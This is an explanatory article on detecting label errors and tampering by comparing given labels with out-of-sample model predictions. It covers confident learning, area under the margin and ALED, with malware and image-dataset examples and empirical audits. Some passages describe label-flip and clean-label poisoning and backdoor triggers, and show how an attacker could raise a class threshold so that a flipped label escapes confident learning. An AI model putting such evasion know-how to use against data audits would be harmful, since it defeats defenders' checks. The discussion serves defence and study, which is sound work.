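# Label-conflict detection: when a confident model disagrees with the given label

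## What a label conflict is and what can cause it

Label-conflict detection checks labelled data by comparing each example's label with a machine-learning model's prediction and flagging examples where the model confidently predicts a different label. People mostly use it to clean datasets, and some use it to look for tampering.

A label conflict is an example whose given label differs from the class that a model predicts with high confidence. For instance, someone submits a file to a shared malware collection as "benign", and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) rates it malicious with 97% confidence. "Benign" is the given label, the class that an annotator, user, tool or data supplier recorded for the example. "Malicious" is the prediction. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to a class, here 0.97. It may or may not match how often the model is right at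 that score, a match called calibration. What counts as high confidence depends on a threshold that somebody chose. This file would be flagged, meaning marked for review, quarantine or deletion, at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.99.

From that record alone nobody can tell whether the label or the prediction is wrong, or whether anyone meant it to be.

### The possible causes

The most ordinary explanation is a label error, meaning the file is malware and its label is wrong by accident. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, attribute such errors to subjective judgement, data-entry mistakes and labelling with too little information, as when a doctor cannot run the test that would settle a diagnosis. Often nobody looks at each example. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, a survey of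 the field, describe hand-written labelling rules that replace scarce experts in fraud detection and cyber security, crowds of annotators who follow the guidelines unevenly, and labels scraped from the web. A rule that mislabels one file will probably mislabel every similar file.

The file may instead be harmless, in which case the label is right and the model is wrong. For example, a remote-administration tool might do many of the things that malware does. Brodley and Friedl call such cases exceptions to the general rule and warn that they can look just like mislabelled examples.

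The chance that a conflicting label is wrong depends on the label source's error rate as well as the model's confidence, so 97% confidence does not mean a 97% chance of a label error. Suppose a well-calibrated model rates each of 10,000 files 97% likely to be malicious, so that 9,700 are malicious and 300 are harmless, and suppose the label source errs at random on 1% of files. Then 97 malicious files are wrongly labeled "benign", and 297 harmless files are correctly labeled "benign". About three quarters of these 394 conflicts are model errors. If the label source errs on 10% of files instead, the conflicts consist of 970 label errors and 270 model errors.

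A label conflict can also be caused deliberately. An attacker who wants a future detector to let a piece of malware through could submit the file unchanged and mark it "benign". This is a label flip, in which someone changes the given label on purpose but leaves the input as it was. In the record, it looks the same as a typing error.

The attacker can also leave the label alone and alter the input. If someone modifies a harmless file so that the classifier confidently classifies it as malware, the label is right and the prediction is wrong. Altering a file can also produce a wrong label. Developers commonly train malware detectors on antivirus verdicts, and *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that an attacker who changes only the file can make those verdicts wrong, so that the given label conflicts with the features the detector uses.

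Finally, there may be no single right label. One vendor might call a program that shows adverts and tracks browsing malicious, while another calls it merely unwanted. George and colleagues define an example as mislabelled when its label differs from *f*(*x*), if the true class is a fixed function *f* of the input *x*. That definition doesn't work when the same input can belong to several classes with different probabilities. If an input belongs to one class with 99% probability and to another with 1%, they ask, is an example labelled with the rarer class mislabelled?

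George and colleagues set a cutoff, τ, and count a label *y* as wrong when its true probability P(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*) falls below it. A rare label with a true probability between 0.005 and 0.05 is therefore an error at τ = 0.05 but legitimate at τ = 0.005. This convention seems workable, but the true probability is unknown, and a model's confidence is only an estimate of it. The cutoff also suits people who care about the common classes, and George and colleagues concede that it may fit badly when the goal is to predict underrepresented cases correctly. When many similar examples split evenly between two classes, they would call none of them mislabelled, and an analyst who "corrected" half of them would only discard information.

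### What the attacks are called

The terms for deliberate tampering come largely from security research. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by whether they happen during training or after deployment.

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or modifies some training examples to change what the trained model does. Label flipping is a kind of data poisoning in which the attacker can change only the labels. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), this helps the attacker because the inputs contain no strange-looking artefacts for the victim to notice.

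A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The NIST glossary gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier produce the attacker's chosen label. Without the trigger, the model can behave normally. The attacker therefore has to plant the trigger in the training data and later add it to the inputs they want the model to misclassify.

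An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an already trained model misclassifies it. Making one requires no access to the model's training.

Researchers use the term "clean-label poisoning" in two senses. Vassilev and colleagues define it by what the attacker can control, which is the training examples but not their labels. They give the example of malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures or some other outside method supply the label. Researchers also use the term for the result, poisoning in which the inputs are altered but the labels still look correct. This second sense is more useful for anyone checking labels. An attack can fit the first sense but not the second: in the attack that Yang and colleagues describe, the attacker has no direct control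 over the labels, but they still end up wrong. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a sample with a clean label is not necessarily clean itself, since people can still recognize a handwritten digit after a lot of noise has been added.

### Where there is a label to check

The check can run only on data that has given labels. Training sets are the obvious example, and most of the research concerns them.

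Attackers can also supply labels through user reports that feed retraining. When people mark a message as spam or vouch for a file, the next version of the model may learn from those labels. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, write that poisoning typically happens when developers retrain a system on data collected in the wild. Vassilev and colleagues describe two cases that fit this pattern. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in an attempt to poison the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. In another incident, attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal threat-intelligence service to misclassify that family. Neither attack necessarily involved flipped labels, but both systems learned continuously from newly received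 samples, which a label check would have to monitor.

Production logs can also acquire labels later, when a bank learns that a payment was fraudulent or an analyst closes an alert with a verdict. By then the decision has been made, but comparing the label with the model's prediction can still keep a bad label out of the next round of training.

Test sets need the same check, because a wrong label there makes a correct prediction count as a mistake. However, Brodley and Friedl observe that if one mechanism labelled all the data, the training and test sets contain the same systematic errors, and high accuracy may only mean that the model has learned those errors. The model then agrees with the wrong labels, so the check finds no conflict.

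Inputs in ordinary live traffic have no given label, so a deployed model's prediction can only be compared with a substitute, such as a second model's prediction, an antivirus result, or the same model's prediction on a slightly changed copy of the input. A disagreement with the substitute can be informative, but both predictions are fallible, and there is no particular reason to trust the substitute over the model.

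### Measuring how good the flags are

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases we want to find that get flagged. Suppose a method ranks ten files from most to least suspicious, and the only two mislabeled files come first and fourth. Flagging the top three gives a precision of 33%, because one of the three flags is correct, and a recall of 50%, because one of the two mislabeled files is caught. Flagging the fourth as well raises precision to 50% and recall to 100%.

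Those figures depend on where the flagging stops, while AUROC and AUPRC measure the quality of the whole ranking. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad file ranks above a randomly chosen good one. With two bad files and eight good ones there are 16 such pairs, and 14 of them are in the right order, which gives 0.875. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at the position of each bad file. Here those precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, which average to 0.75.

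AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when bad examples are rare. Suppose the two bad files are ranked tenth and twentieth in a collection of 1,000. AUROC is 0.986, which looks excellent, but AUPRC is only 0.10, because an analyst starting from the top opens nine good files before each bad one. AUPRC is therefore a much better guide to the workload for anyone staffing the review.

All four measures also depend on what the flags are supposed to find. A flag on an accidentally mislabelled file counts as correct when the goal is to find label errors, but as a false alarm when the goal is to find saboteurs. Precision measured in dataset cleaning therefore can't be assumed to hold in security.

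### Where the idea comes from

The practice of checking labels against a model's predictions is more than fifty years old. As Brodley and Friedl recount, Wilson in 1972 used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example by a vote among the examples most similar to it. Wilson kept only the examples whose labels matched the vote of their three nearest neighbours, and built the final classifier from them. This procedure, now called edited nearest neighbours, removed an example for any disagreement, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

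Brodley and Friedl turned this into a general method. They split the training data into parts, trained several different learning algorithms on all parts but one, and used the resulting classifiers to predict the labels in the part left out. These predictions are out-of-sample, meaning that the classifiers were not trained on the examples they label. This matters because a model trained on a wrong label may have memorised it. A majority filter removes an example when more than half of the classifiers predict a different label from the given one, and a consensus filter removes it only when all of them do. On five datasets prone to labelling errors, filtering significantly improved the accuracy of the final classifier for noise levels up to 30%.

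The consensus filter discards fewer correctly labelled examples than majority voting, but it keeps more mislabelled ones. Suppose three classifiers each wrongly reject 10% of correctly labelled examples and wrongly accept 10% of mislabelled ones, with independent errors. Majority voting cuts both rates to 2.8%. Consensus discards only 0.1% of the correctly labelled examples but keeps about 27% of the mislabelled ones. Brodley and Friedl therefore prefer consensus when data are scarce and majority voting when they are plentiful. Independence is an optimistic assumption, and voting helps little when all the classifiers misjudge the same unusual file.

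Security researchers took up the same approach to defend against poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and defences that cleaned the training data soon followed. Paudice and colleagues returned to nearest neighbours to counter deliberate label flips. Their method finds an example's *k* nearest neighbours and gives the example their most common label if the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 1. They reasoned that an aggressive attacker will flip points far from the boundary between the classes, where a wrong label stands out among its neighbours. An attacker who picks less conspicuous points is harder to counter, and they left that case to future work.

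They called this label sanitisation. Researchers who aren't considering an attacker usually call it mislabel detection or label-error detection. The second term often appears in connection with a method called confident learning, and older work uses "editing" and "data cleaning". "Label conflict" describes what these methods look for without presuming that the label is wrong. The separate vocabularies reflect a division of labour between researchers. George and colleagues, for example, exclude data poisoning from their survey. Security research continues, and *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) covers auditing training labels for backdoors that an attacker plants through labels alone.

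## How a conflict is scored

Most label checks hold out one part of the data at a time, as Brodley and Friedl did, a procedure now usually called cross-validation. Brodley and Friedl counted votes, but most checks give each example a score instead. Suppose a security team splits 10,000 files at random into five parts, called folds. It trains five classifiers on the given labels, leaving out a different fold each time, and each classifier gives every file in its left-out fold a probability for each class. The team then computes a label-quality score for each file by comparing these probabilities with the given label, and sorts the files so that those whose labels fit worst come first.

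The team uses the classifiers only to produce predictions and can discard them afterwards. No one ever needs to know which labels are right.

### Why the classifier must not have seen the label

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, note that large neural networks can reach zero training error even on randomly assigned labels. Such a network can memorise a wrong label and later predict it confidently, so the check misses the error.

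An out-of-sample prediction comes from a classifier trained without the file's own label. But if a near-identical file in another fold has the same wrong label, the classifier can learn the error from that file. Malware authors often produce many slight variants of one program, so it makes sense to keep each family within a single fold. However, the classifier may then have to classify a family unlike any in its training data.

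Wrong labels in the other folds can also make the classifier less accurate overall. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) randomly changed 60% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then ran confident learning, a method explained below, on predictions from a network fully retrained on the altered labels, using ten rounds of cross-validation. The method reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.765. When they left a pretrained network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the method reached 0.971 and took about a twentieth of the computing time. They suggest that the fully retrained network had overfitted to the wrong labels.

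Cross-validation also multiplies the amount of training required. An alternative is to use predictions recorded during one ordinary training run. Networks tend to learn the patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions, so these predictions can reveal a wrong label before the network memorises it. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared the two approaches on image and tabular data, with every method flagging as many examples as there were wrong labels. Out-of-sample predictions did not consistently improve detection, and for most methods other than confident learning, predictions gathered during training were preferable.

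With a suitable test, a finished model can be enough to find wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares confident learning, which needed four extra training runs, with an audit that used only the final model. Across several versions of CIFAR-10, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.967–0.998 for confident learning and 0.958–0.995 for the audit. The extra runs mattered more on a version of the hundred-class CIFAR-100 with human labelling mistakes, where 41.3% of the labels were wrong. Confident learning estimated the share at 34.7% and the audit at 19.2%.

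Out-of-sample prediction is essential when the check only compares a finished model's prediction with the label. It matters less for methods that use other evidence of how the model handled the example.

### Scores from one set of predictions

Let *y* be the given label and *p*(*k*) the probability that the model assigns to class *k*.

The simplest score is the probability of the given label, also called self-confidence:

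self-confidence = *p*(*y*)

A conflict can be scored by the probability the model gives to the file's current label. A file labelled "benign" that the model rates 97% likely to be malicious scores 0.03. This score needs only the model's probabilities, but it is misleading when some classes are harder for the model than others. Correctly labelled examples of a hard class then get low scores and fill the top of the review queue. George and colleagues warn that this often happens to rare classes, whose examples may be the most useful in the dataset.

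The loss is the quantity that a classifier's training usually tries to reduce:

loss = −log *p*(*y*)

A high loss is suspicious. The file above has a loss of 3.5, against 0.69 for a file whose label gets a probability of 0.5. The loss is convenient because training software computes it anyway, but, as Pickler and colleagues note, it ranks examples in the same order as self-confidence. The two orders can differ when the scores are averaged over several rounds of training, because a single bad round can dominate the average loss. If a label's probability is 0.5 in both of two rounds, the average loss is 0.69. If it is 0.99 in one round and 0.01 in the other, the average probability is still 0.5, but the average loss is 2.3.

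The margin compares the given label with its strongest rival:

margin = *p*(*y*) − the largest *p*(*k*) among the other classes

A negative margin means that the model gives another class a higher probability than the given label. With two classes, the margin equals 2*p*(*y*) − 1, so it ranks examples in the same order as self-confidence. With more classes, the margin also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose the given label has a probability of 0.30, which is its self-confidence. If one other class has 0.65, the margin is −0.35 and the model predicts that class instead. If seven other classes have 0.10 each, the margin is +0.20 and the model predicts the given label.

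People also compute the margin from logits, the raw class scores that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities. Logits have no upper limit, so they preserve differences between predictions whose probabilities are nearly equal, such as 0.999 and 0.9999. Pickler and colleagues got their most reliable results by averaging an example's probabilities over all rounds of training, converting the averages back to the logit scale and computing the margin there, though no method was best in every setting.

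All these scores depend on the model's calibration. If the model is confidently wrong about a harmless file, the correct label gets a very poor score.

Neighbour disagreement needs no trained classifier:

neighbour disagreement = (number of the *k* nearest neighbours whose given label is not *y*) / *k*

An example scores 0.8 if eight of its ten nearest neighbours have a different label. This requires a good measure of similarity, which for images and text is now usually the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a pretrained network uses to represent its inputs. That network may never have seen the labels under test. Srikanth and colleagues tested a version called SimiFeat, which gives closer neighbours more weight and takes a vote over 21 rounds of slightly altered images. On CIFAR-100, its F1 was 0.881 when 60% of the labels were wrong at random. It fell to 0.498 when 10% were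 wrong and each wrong label was the one a trained model ranked as most plausible. Part of that drop comes from the lower error rate, because high precision is harder to achieve when errors are rarer, but plausible errors also tend to have neighbours that share the wrong label. Neighbour disagreement also fails where examples are too sparse for the nearest ones to be similar.

### Area under the margin

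Pleiss and colleagues record the margin throughout training. Let *z*ₜ(*k*) be the logit for class *k* at epoch *t*, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Over *T* epochs,

AUM = (1/*T*) × the sum over all epochs of [*z*ₜ(*y*) − the largest *z*ₜ(*k*) among the other classes]

Despite its name, the area under the margin (AUM) is simply the average logit margin.

Pleiss and colleagues use a photograph of a bird mislabelled "dog" to explain why the average margin helps detect wrong labels. Training on this photograph pushes the network towards predicting "dog", while updates from correctly labelled bird photographs push it towards "bird". The "bird" logit stays higher for most of training, so the average margin is negative even if the network eventually memorises "dog". A correctly labelled photograph of an unusual dog breed is also hard to learn, but updates from other dog photographs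 push the network towards "dog", so the photograph's margin usually ends up positive.

The sign of the AUM usually shows whether a label is correct, but not always. With 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100 wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM, so zero is a poor cutoff. Pleiss and colleagues instead set the cutoff using examples they know are mislabelled, which they create by moving randomly chosen examples into a fake class. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them, so their AUMs show what values to expect from wrong labels in that dataset. The procedure flags every other example whose AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of the fake class. Training stops before the learning rate first drops, because the network would otherwise converge and memorise the difficult examples. A second run puts different examples in the fake class, so that those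 used in the first run can also be checked.

For *N* examples and *c* real classes, the fake class contains *N*/(*c* + 1) examples. That is about 9% of the data with ten classes and a third in a two-class problem such as malicious versus benign. A third seems a lot to remove from each training run.

Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on labels they had replaced uniformly at random. At high noise levels, precision and recall were both consistently at least 90%. Results were weakest with many classes and few wrong labels. When 40% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong, removing the flagged images cut a network's test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% it reached when trained only on the correctly labelled images.

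AUM needs the logits from every epoch, so someone with only a finished model cannot compute it. It also relies on similar, correctly labelled examples to lower the margin of a mislabelled one. If someone has marked an entire malware family "benign", few such examples exist and the margins may look normal. George and colleagues add that the fake class gives a good cutoff only if its errors resemble the dataset's real ones, which random reassignment does not ensure.

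### Confident learning

A ranking doesn't show how many labels are wrong or where to stop flagging. In *Confident Learning* (2019), Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang developed a method that estimates both, and released it in the software package cleanlab. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) lists it and AUM as prominent approaches to finding label errors, both of which train models on the corrupted data.

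Confident learning needs only the given labels and out-of-sample probabilities. The first step is to compute a threshold for each class *j*:

*t*(*j*) = the average of *p*(*j*) over all examples whose given label is *j*

The threshold *t*(*j*) is the model's typical confidence in class *j* for examples labeled *j*. The second step is to count an example as probably belonging to class *j* if *p*(*j*) is at least *t*(*j*). If an example reaches the threshold for several classes, it is counted in the one with the highest probability. If it reaches none, it is left out. The counts go into a table called the confident joint, with given labels as rows and probable true classes as columns. Examples off the diagonal are suspected of being mislabeled.

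Six invented files show how this works. Three are labelled "benign" and three "malicious".

| File | Given label | *p*(benign) | *p*(malicious) | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | 0.95 | 0.05 | benign |
| 2 | benign | 0.90 | 0.10 | benign |
| 3 | benign | 0.10 | 0.90 | malicious |
| 4 | malicious | 0.05 | 0.95 | malicious |
| 5 | malicious | 0.20 | 0.80 | malicious |
| 6 | malicious | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |

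The threshold for "benign" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.10)/3 = 0.65, and for "malicious" it is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.45)/3 = 0.733. The confident counts are therefore:

| | Probably benign | Probably malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled benign | 2 | 1 |
| Labelled malicious | 0 | 2 |

Only File 3 is flagged, because its malicious-probability of 0.90 is well above 0.733. The model's top class for File 6, "benign", also differs from the file's label, but its benign-probability of 0.55 is below the 0.65 typical of files labelled "benign", so File 6 is not flagged. A rule that flags every disagreement would flag both files.

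The third step estimates how common each kind of error is. File 6 is missing from the table, so the method scales each row up to the true number of files with that label. The "malicious" row becomes 0 and 3, and the "benign" row stays at 2 and 1. Dividing the counts by six gives an estimated error rate of one label in six. The scaled table also implies that four of the files are really malicious and that one of those four is mislabeled.

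Northcutt and colleagues compare five ways to select suspects from all this:

- flag every example whose top class differs from its label, which they use as a baseline;
- flag the off-diagonal examples in the table, which is their default;
- take the estimated number of errors for each given label, and flag that many of its examples with the lowest self-confidence;
- take the estimated number for each off-diagonal cell, and flag that many examples with the largest gap between the suspected class and the given one;
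- flag only the examples that both of the previous two rules select.

Here every rule except the baseline selects file 3 alone.

Separate thresholds matter when a model is more confident about some classes than others. If a model greatly overstates the probability of "malicious" for every file, the baseline would classify nearly all of them as malicious. With confident learning, *t*(malicious) rises along with the probabilities, which largely cancels out the bias.

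However, wrong labels also lower the threshold for the class they assign. File 3's suspect label, for example, lowers *t*(benign) from 0.925 to 0.65.

In tests on CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% or 40% of the labels at random, affecting some pairs of classes more than others. The default rule had a precision of 67–78% and a recall of 84–91%. It can do much worse on real errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which audited every label in a test set of 40,000 document pages, reports that the default settings found less than a quarter of the wrong labels.

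### What the guarantee assumes

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the off-diagonal examples are exactly the mislabelled ones. The proof is reassuring when the wrong labels are honest mistakes, but an attacker can violate most of its conditions.

Conflict-scoring methods assume that every example has one true class and that its input is free of errors. The first assumption is doubtful for programs that vendors classify differently, and the second does not hold when an attacker alters a file.

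They also assume that mislabelling depends only on the true class. In their example, a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every leopard is equally likely to be mislabelled. This is an approximation even for honest annotators, who make more mistakes on blurry photographs. An attacker who flips the labels of only one malware family violates the assumption outright. Because the flips are concentrated in that family, the classifiers in every fold can learn that it is benign.

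Another condition is that examples that truly belong to a class must receive its label at a higher rate than examples of any other class do. With two classes, this holds as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. An attacker who contributes a few per cent of a large dataset is unlikely to violate this condition. But in a dataset with many classes, one attacker might supply most of the examples of a rare class and violate it for that class.

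The remaining conditions on the model are that no example reaches two thresholds at once, and that each predicted probability falls on the same side of its threshold as the ideal probability. The ideal probability is the rate at which examples of that true class receive the label in question. The method therefore tolerates quite large errors in the predicted probabilities, as long as they stay on the correct side of their thresholds. But an attacker can push a probability across its threshold by altering a file to lower its score or by poisoning the training data.

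An attacker can also move the threshold. Suppose someone wants file 3 to keep its "benign" label and submits six correctly labelled malicious files that each score 0.99. If the other scores stay the same, *t*(malicious) rises to (2.20 + 5.94)/9 = 0.904, and file 3, at 0.90, is no longer a suspect. Checking the six new labels would not expose the attack, because they are all correct. File 3 would still have the lowest self-confidence of all the files, so it is worth reviewing the plain ranking as well as the selected suspects.

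### Adaptive Label Error Detection

In *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (January 2026), Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues propose ALED, a detector for two-class problems that uses a network's internal activations instead of its final predictions. They argue that a network's last layers are the most likely to overfit to wrong labels, while the layer before the output may still separate the true classes.

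ALED starts from a network already trained on the noisy labels and removes its final classifying layer. Each image then becomes a long list of numbers, its features. ALED reduces these to a few dimensions, consisting of the direction that joins the averages of the two given classes plus some random directions. In this smaller space it fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) to each class, with a technique that resists outliers, so that a minority of wrong labels should not distort the fit much. Finally it calculates

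Λ = (likelihood of the features under the other class) / (likelihood under the given class)

and flags the example if Λ is above 2. To reduce the effect of chance, it averages the likelihoods over ten sets of random directions.

Chaudhry and colleagues call the approach Bayesian, although the flagging rule uses no prior probability. Bayes' rule can turn Λ into a probability that the label is wrong. If both classes are equally common, Λ = 2 gives a probability of two thirds. Chaudhry and colleagues used this conversion to assess the ranking, with the shares of the given labels as priors.

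They tested ALED against confident learning on four sets of medical images in which they had flipped 5% of the labels at random. These are averages over three trials with a pretrained DenseNet121, a standard image network:

| Images | Recall, confident learning | Recall, ALED | Precision, confident learning | Precision, ALED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) | 42.3% | 84.7% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
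| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 28.9% | 90.7% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Retinas (RetinaMNIST) | 14.2% | 46.9% | 25.5% | 32.2% |
| Breast scans (BreastMNIST) | 0% | 7.4% | 0% | 28.6% |

At these rates, in a set of 1,000 X-rays with 50 wrong labels, ALED would find about 42 of the wrong labels and raise 8 false alarms, while confident learning would find 21 and raise one false alarm. Both methods did badly on the breast scans, which had only 546 training images.

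Much of the difference comes from where each method stops flagging. Chaudhry and colleagues report that ALED and confident learning often had similar AUPRC, so confident learning frequently ranked the images about as well as ALED but flagged too few. Checking more of its ranking might close much of the gap. ALED's threshold made little difference. On the X-rays, raising it from 1 to 50 lowered recall only from 87.7% to 83.8%.

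ALED's advantage also shrank without pretraining. When the same network started from random values, ALED still found 89.6% of the wrong labels on the X-rays, against 67.1% for confident learning, but its precision fell to 56.8%, compared with 95.8% for confident learning. This is probably because features in such networks are further from Gaussian. Problems with more than two classes require a series of one-against-the-rest comparisons, which adds computation.

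In another test, with 10% of the X-ray labels wrong, Chaudhry and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained. Test error fell by 33.8% with ALED and by 6.2% with confident learning. They conclude that recall often matters more than precision, because a network can memorise an error that the check misses, whereas a large dataset can spare some good examples. That seems right for automatic deletion but less convincing when an analyst has to open every flagged file.

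### The choice of model

Any classifier can supply the predictions, and the choice of classifier may matter as much as the score. George and colleagues describe detectors as ways of probing a trained model, and they varied the model separately from the detector in their benchmark. They ran ten detection methods, including AUM and confident learning, on 19 text and tabular datasets, and trained about three million models. The wrong labels came from imperfect labelling rules or random reassignment.

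George and colleagues compared two underlying models, a linear classifier on transformed features and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The linear model was clearly the better choice. They had expected that using one type of model to detect errors and the other as the final classifier would combine the strengths of both, but they found no such benefit.

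Detectors also did better on datasets where the underlying model predicted well. This is only a correlation, and an easy dataset probably makes both prediction and detection easier. Still, it suggests that a team should get its classifier working before choosing a score. George and colleagues found no clear winner among the detectors. AGRA, which checks whether an example pushes the model in a different direction from other examples, was among the most consistent, but its results overlapped heavily with the rest.

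The detectors needed some verified labels to be useful for automatic filtering. When George and colleagues tuned the settings on verified examples, filtering usually improved the final classifier. When they tuned on examples with the same kinds of errors as the training data, filtering gave no improvement, and the setting that looked best was often to remove nothing, because an error that appears in both sets looks like a correct label. They question whether to use verified examples to tune a filter when a classifier could learn from them directly.

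They also found no clear correlation between a method's performance on random errors and its performance on errors from labelling rules. The rule-based errors were mostly harder because they follow patterns a model can learn. The tests of AUM and ALED described above used random errors, so their high recall may not carry over to labels produced by a faulty rule, let alone labels chosen by an attacker.

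## What flagged examples turn out to be

People have to examine the unflagged examples as well as the flagged ones to learn what a check misses on real data. Larson and Leach organised such a review for RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages made public through litigation against American tobacco companies. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as "letter", "memo" or "invoice". *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* describes how seven student volunteers spent about two years checking all the pages.

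### A review of every label

The creators of RVL-CDIP never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria and revised them as difficult cases came up. A reviewer marked each page "yes" if it clearly met the criteria for its label, "no" if it clearly failed them, and "unsure" if it was ambiguous. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers.

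About 10.5% of the labels were found to be wrong. Of all the pages, 5.2% fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different category and 1.5% fit two or more.

Larson and Leach then tested confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using out-of-sample predictions from eleven models trained on the original labels. The reviewers found that 4,719 of these pages (11.8%) had a wrong label or one they couldn't settle. Depending on the model, confident learning flagged 2.2–6.6% of the pages. Between 39.7% and 57.1% of its flags were correct, and it found 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels.

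LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, gave the highest precision and the lowest recall. With its predictions, the method flagged about 880 pages and was right about roughly 500 of them, but missed more than 4,200 wrong labels. Of the unflagged pages, 10.8% still had wrong labels, compared with 11.8% of all pages, so the absence of a flag was almost no evidence that a label was correct.

### Why the method missed so many errors

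Confident learning missed errors partly because it flagged too few pages. It estimated that only 2.0–6.0% of the labels were wrong, and it flagged only slightly more pages than that. There were actually 4,719 wrong labels. When Larson and Leach took the same number of pages, choosing those with the lowest label-quality scores, 34.5–40.0% of them had wrong labels. Recall is the same as precision at this cutoff, so flagging that many pages would catch many more errors but still miss at least 60% of them.

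The models had learned many of the remaining errors from the training pages. Reviewers moved 3,878 "letter" pages to another category, and 3,253 of them (84%) were memos. The training pages also contain memos labeled "letter". In the "letter" category, 30.7% of the test labels were wrong, but on average the method flagged 5.6% of the pages and found 12.3% of the errors. In "presentation", where 6.3% of the labels were wrong, it flagged 9.0% of the pages and found 40.2% of the errors.

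The test set includes 54 placeholder pages with a notice that an image is not available online. They belong in none of the 16 categories, but 43 of them are labeled "advertisement", as are most such pages in the whole collection. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54, so they disagreed with the label on only the other 11 pages, where both the label and the prediction are wrong.

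Two other explanations fit the figures less well. The method found errors with a known correction about as often as the rest, which suggests that pages belonging in no category are not especially hard to catch, even though the model has no correct class to predict for them. Near-duplicates also seem an unlikely explanation. Although 35.2% of the test pages have one in the training set, possibly with the same wrong label, recall was lowest (5.1%) in "email", where only 7% of pages have one, and was 36.0% in "specification", where 82% do.

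Larson and Leach argue that area under the margin and ranking by loss share this weakness, though they tested only confident learning.

The review is also imperfect. On a sample of 1,500 pages, the reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review criteria describe the boundary between letters and memos as often unclear, so some of the labels counted as errors there may only conflict with a definition that the original labellers never saw.

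With models trained on corrected labels, confident learning still flagged 0.9–3.8% of the 36,446 pages in the corrected test set. If the corrections are right, these flags are model errors, and a team should expect some even on a clean dataset.

### When people check only the flags

Checking only the flagged examples is much cheaper. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten widely used datasets, with confident learning choosing the examples and crowd workers judging them. Five workers saw each example, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them thought it applied. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. That is close to the precision on RVL-CDIP, but the average hides a wide range:

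| Dataset | Flagged examples | Labels judged wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Some of the false alarms were unusual examples with correct labels, such as an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit and a close crop of part of a sewing machine. Brodley and Friedl warned about such exceptions.

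Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The true rate could be much higher, because nobody checked the unflagged examples. On RVL-CDIP, checking only the flags would have confirmed wrong labels on 1.3–2.7% of the pages, depending on the model, while the full review found them on 11.8%.

They also found that larger models were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the wrong labels in the test data. So a model that scores better on the given labels may be no better at finding errors in them.

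This study counts several different outcomes as wrong labels. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels judged wrong, a majority of workers preferred the model's suggestion for only 1,428. A majority thought both labels applied for 597 and neither applied for 293, and there was no majority for the other 598. Among the film reviews, 552 of the 725 supposed errors had no majority. If five readers can't agree whether a review is favourable, it is hard to call the original label a mistake.

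### Errors and legitimate disagreements

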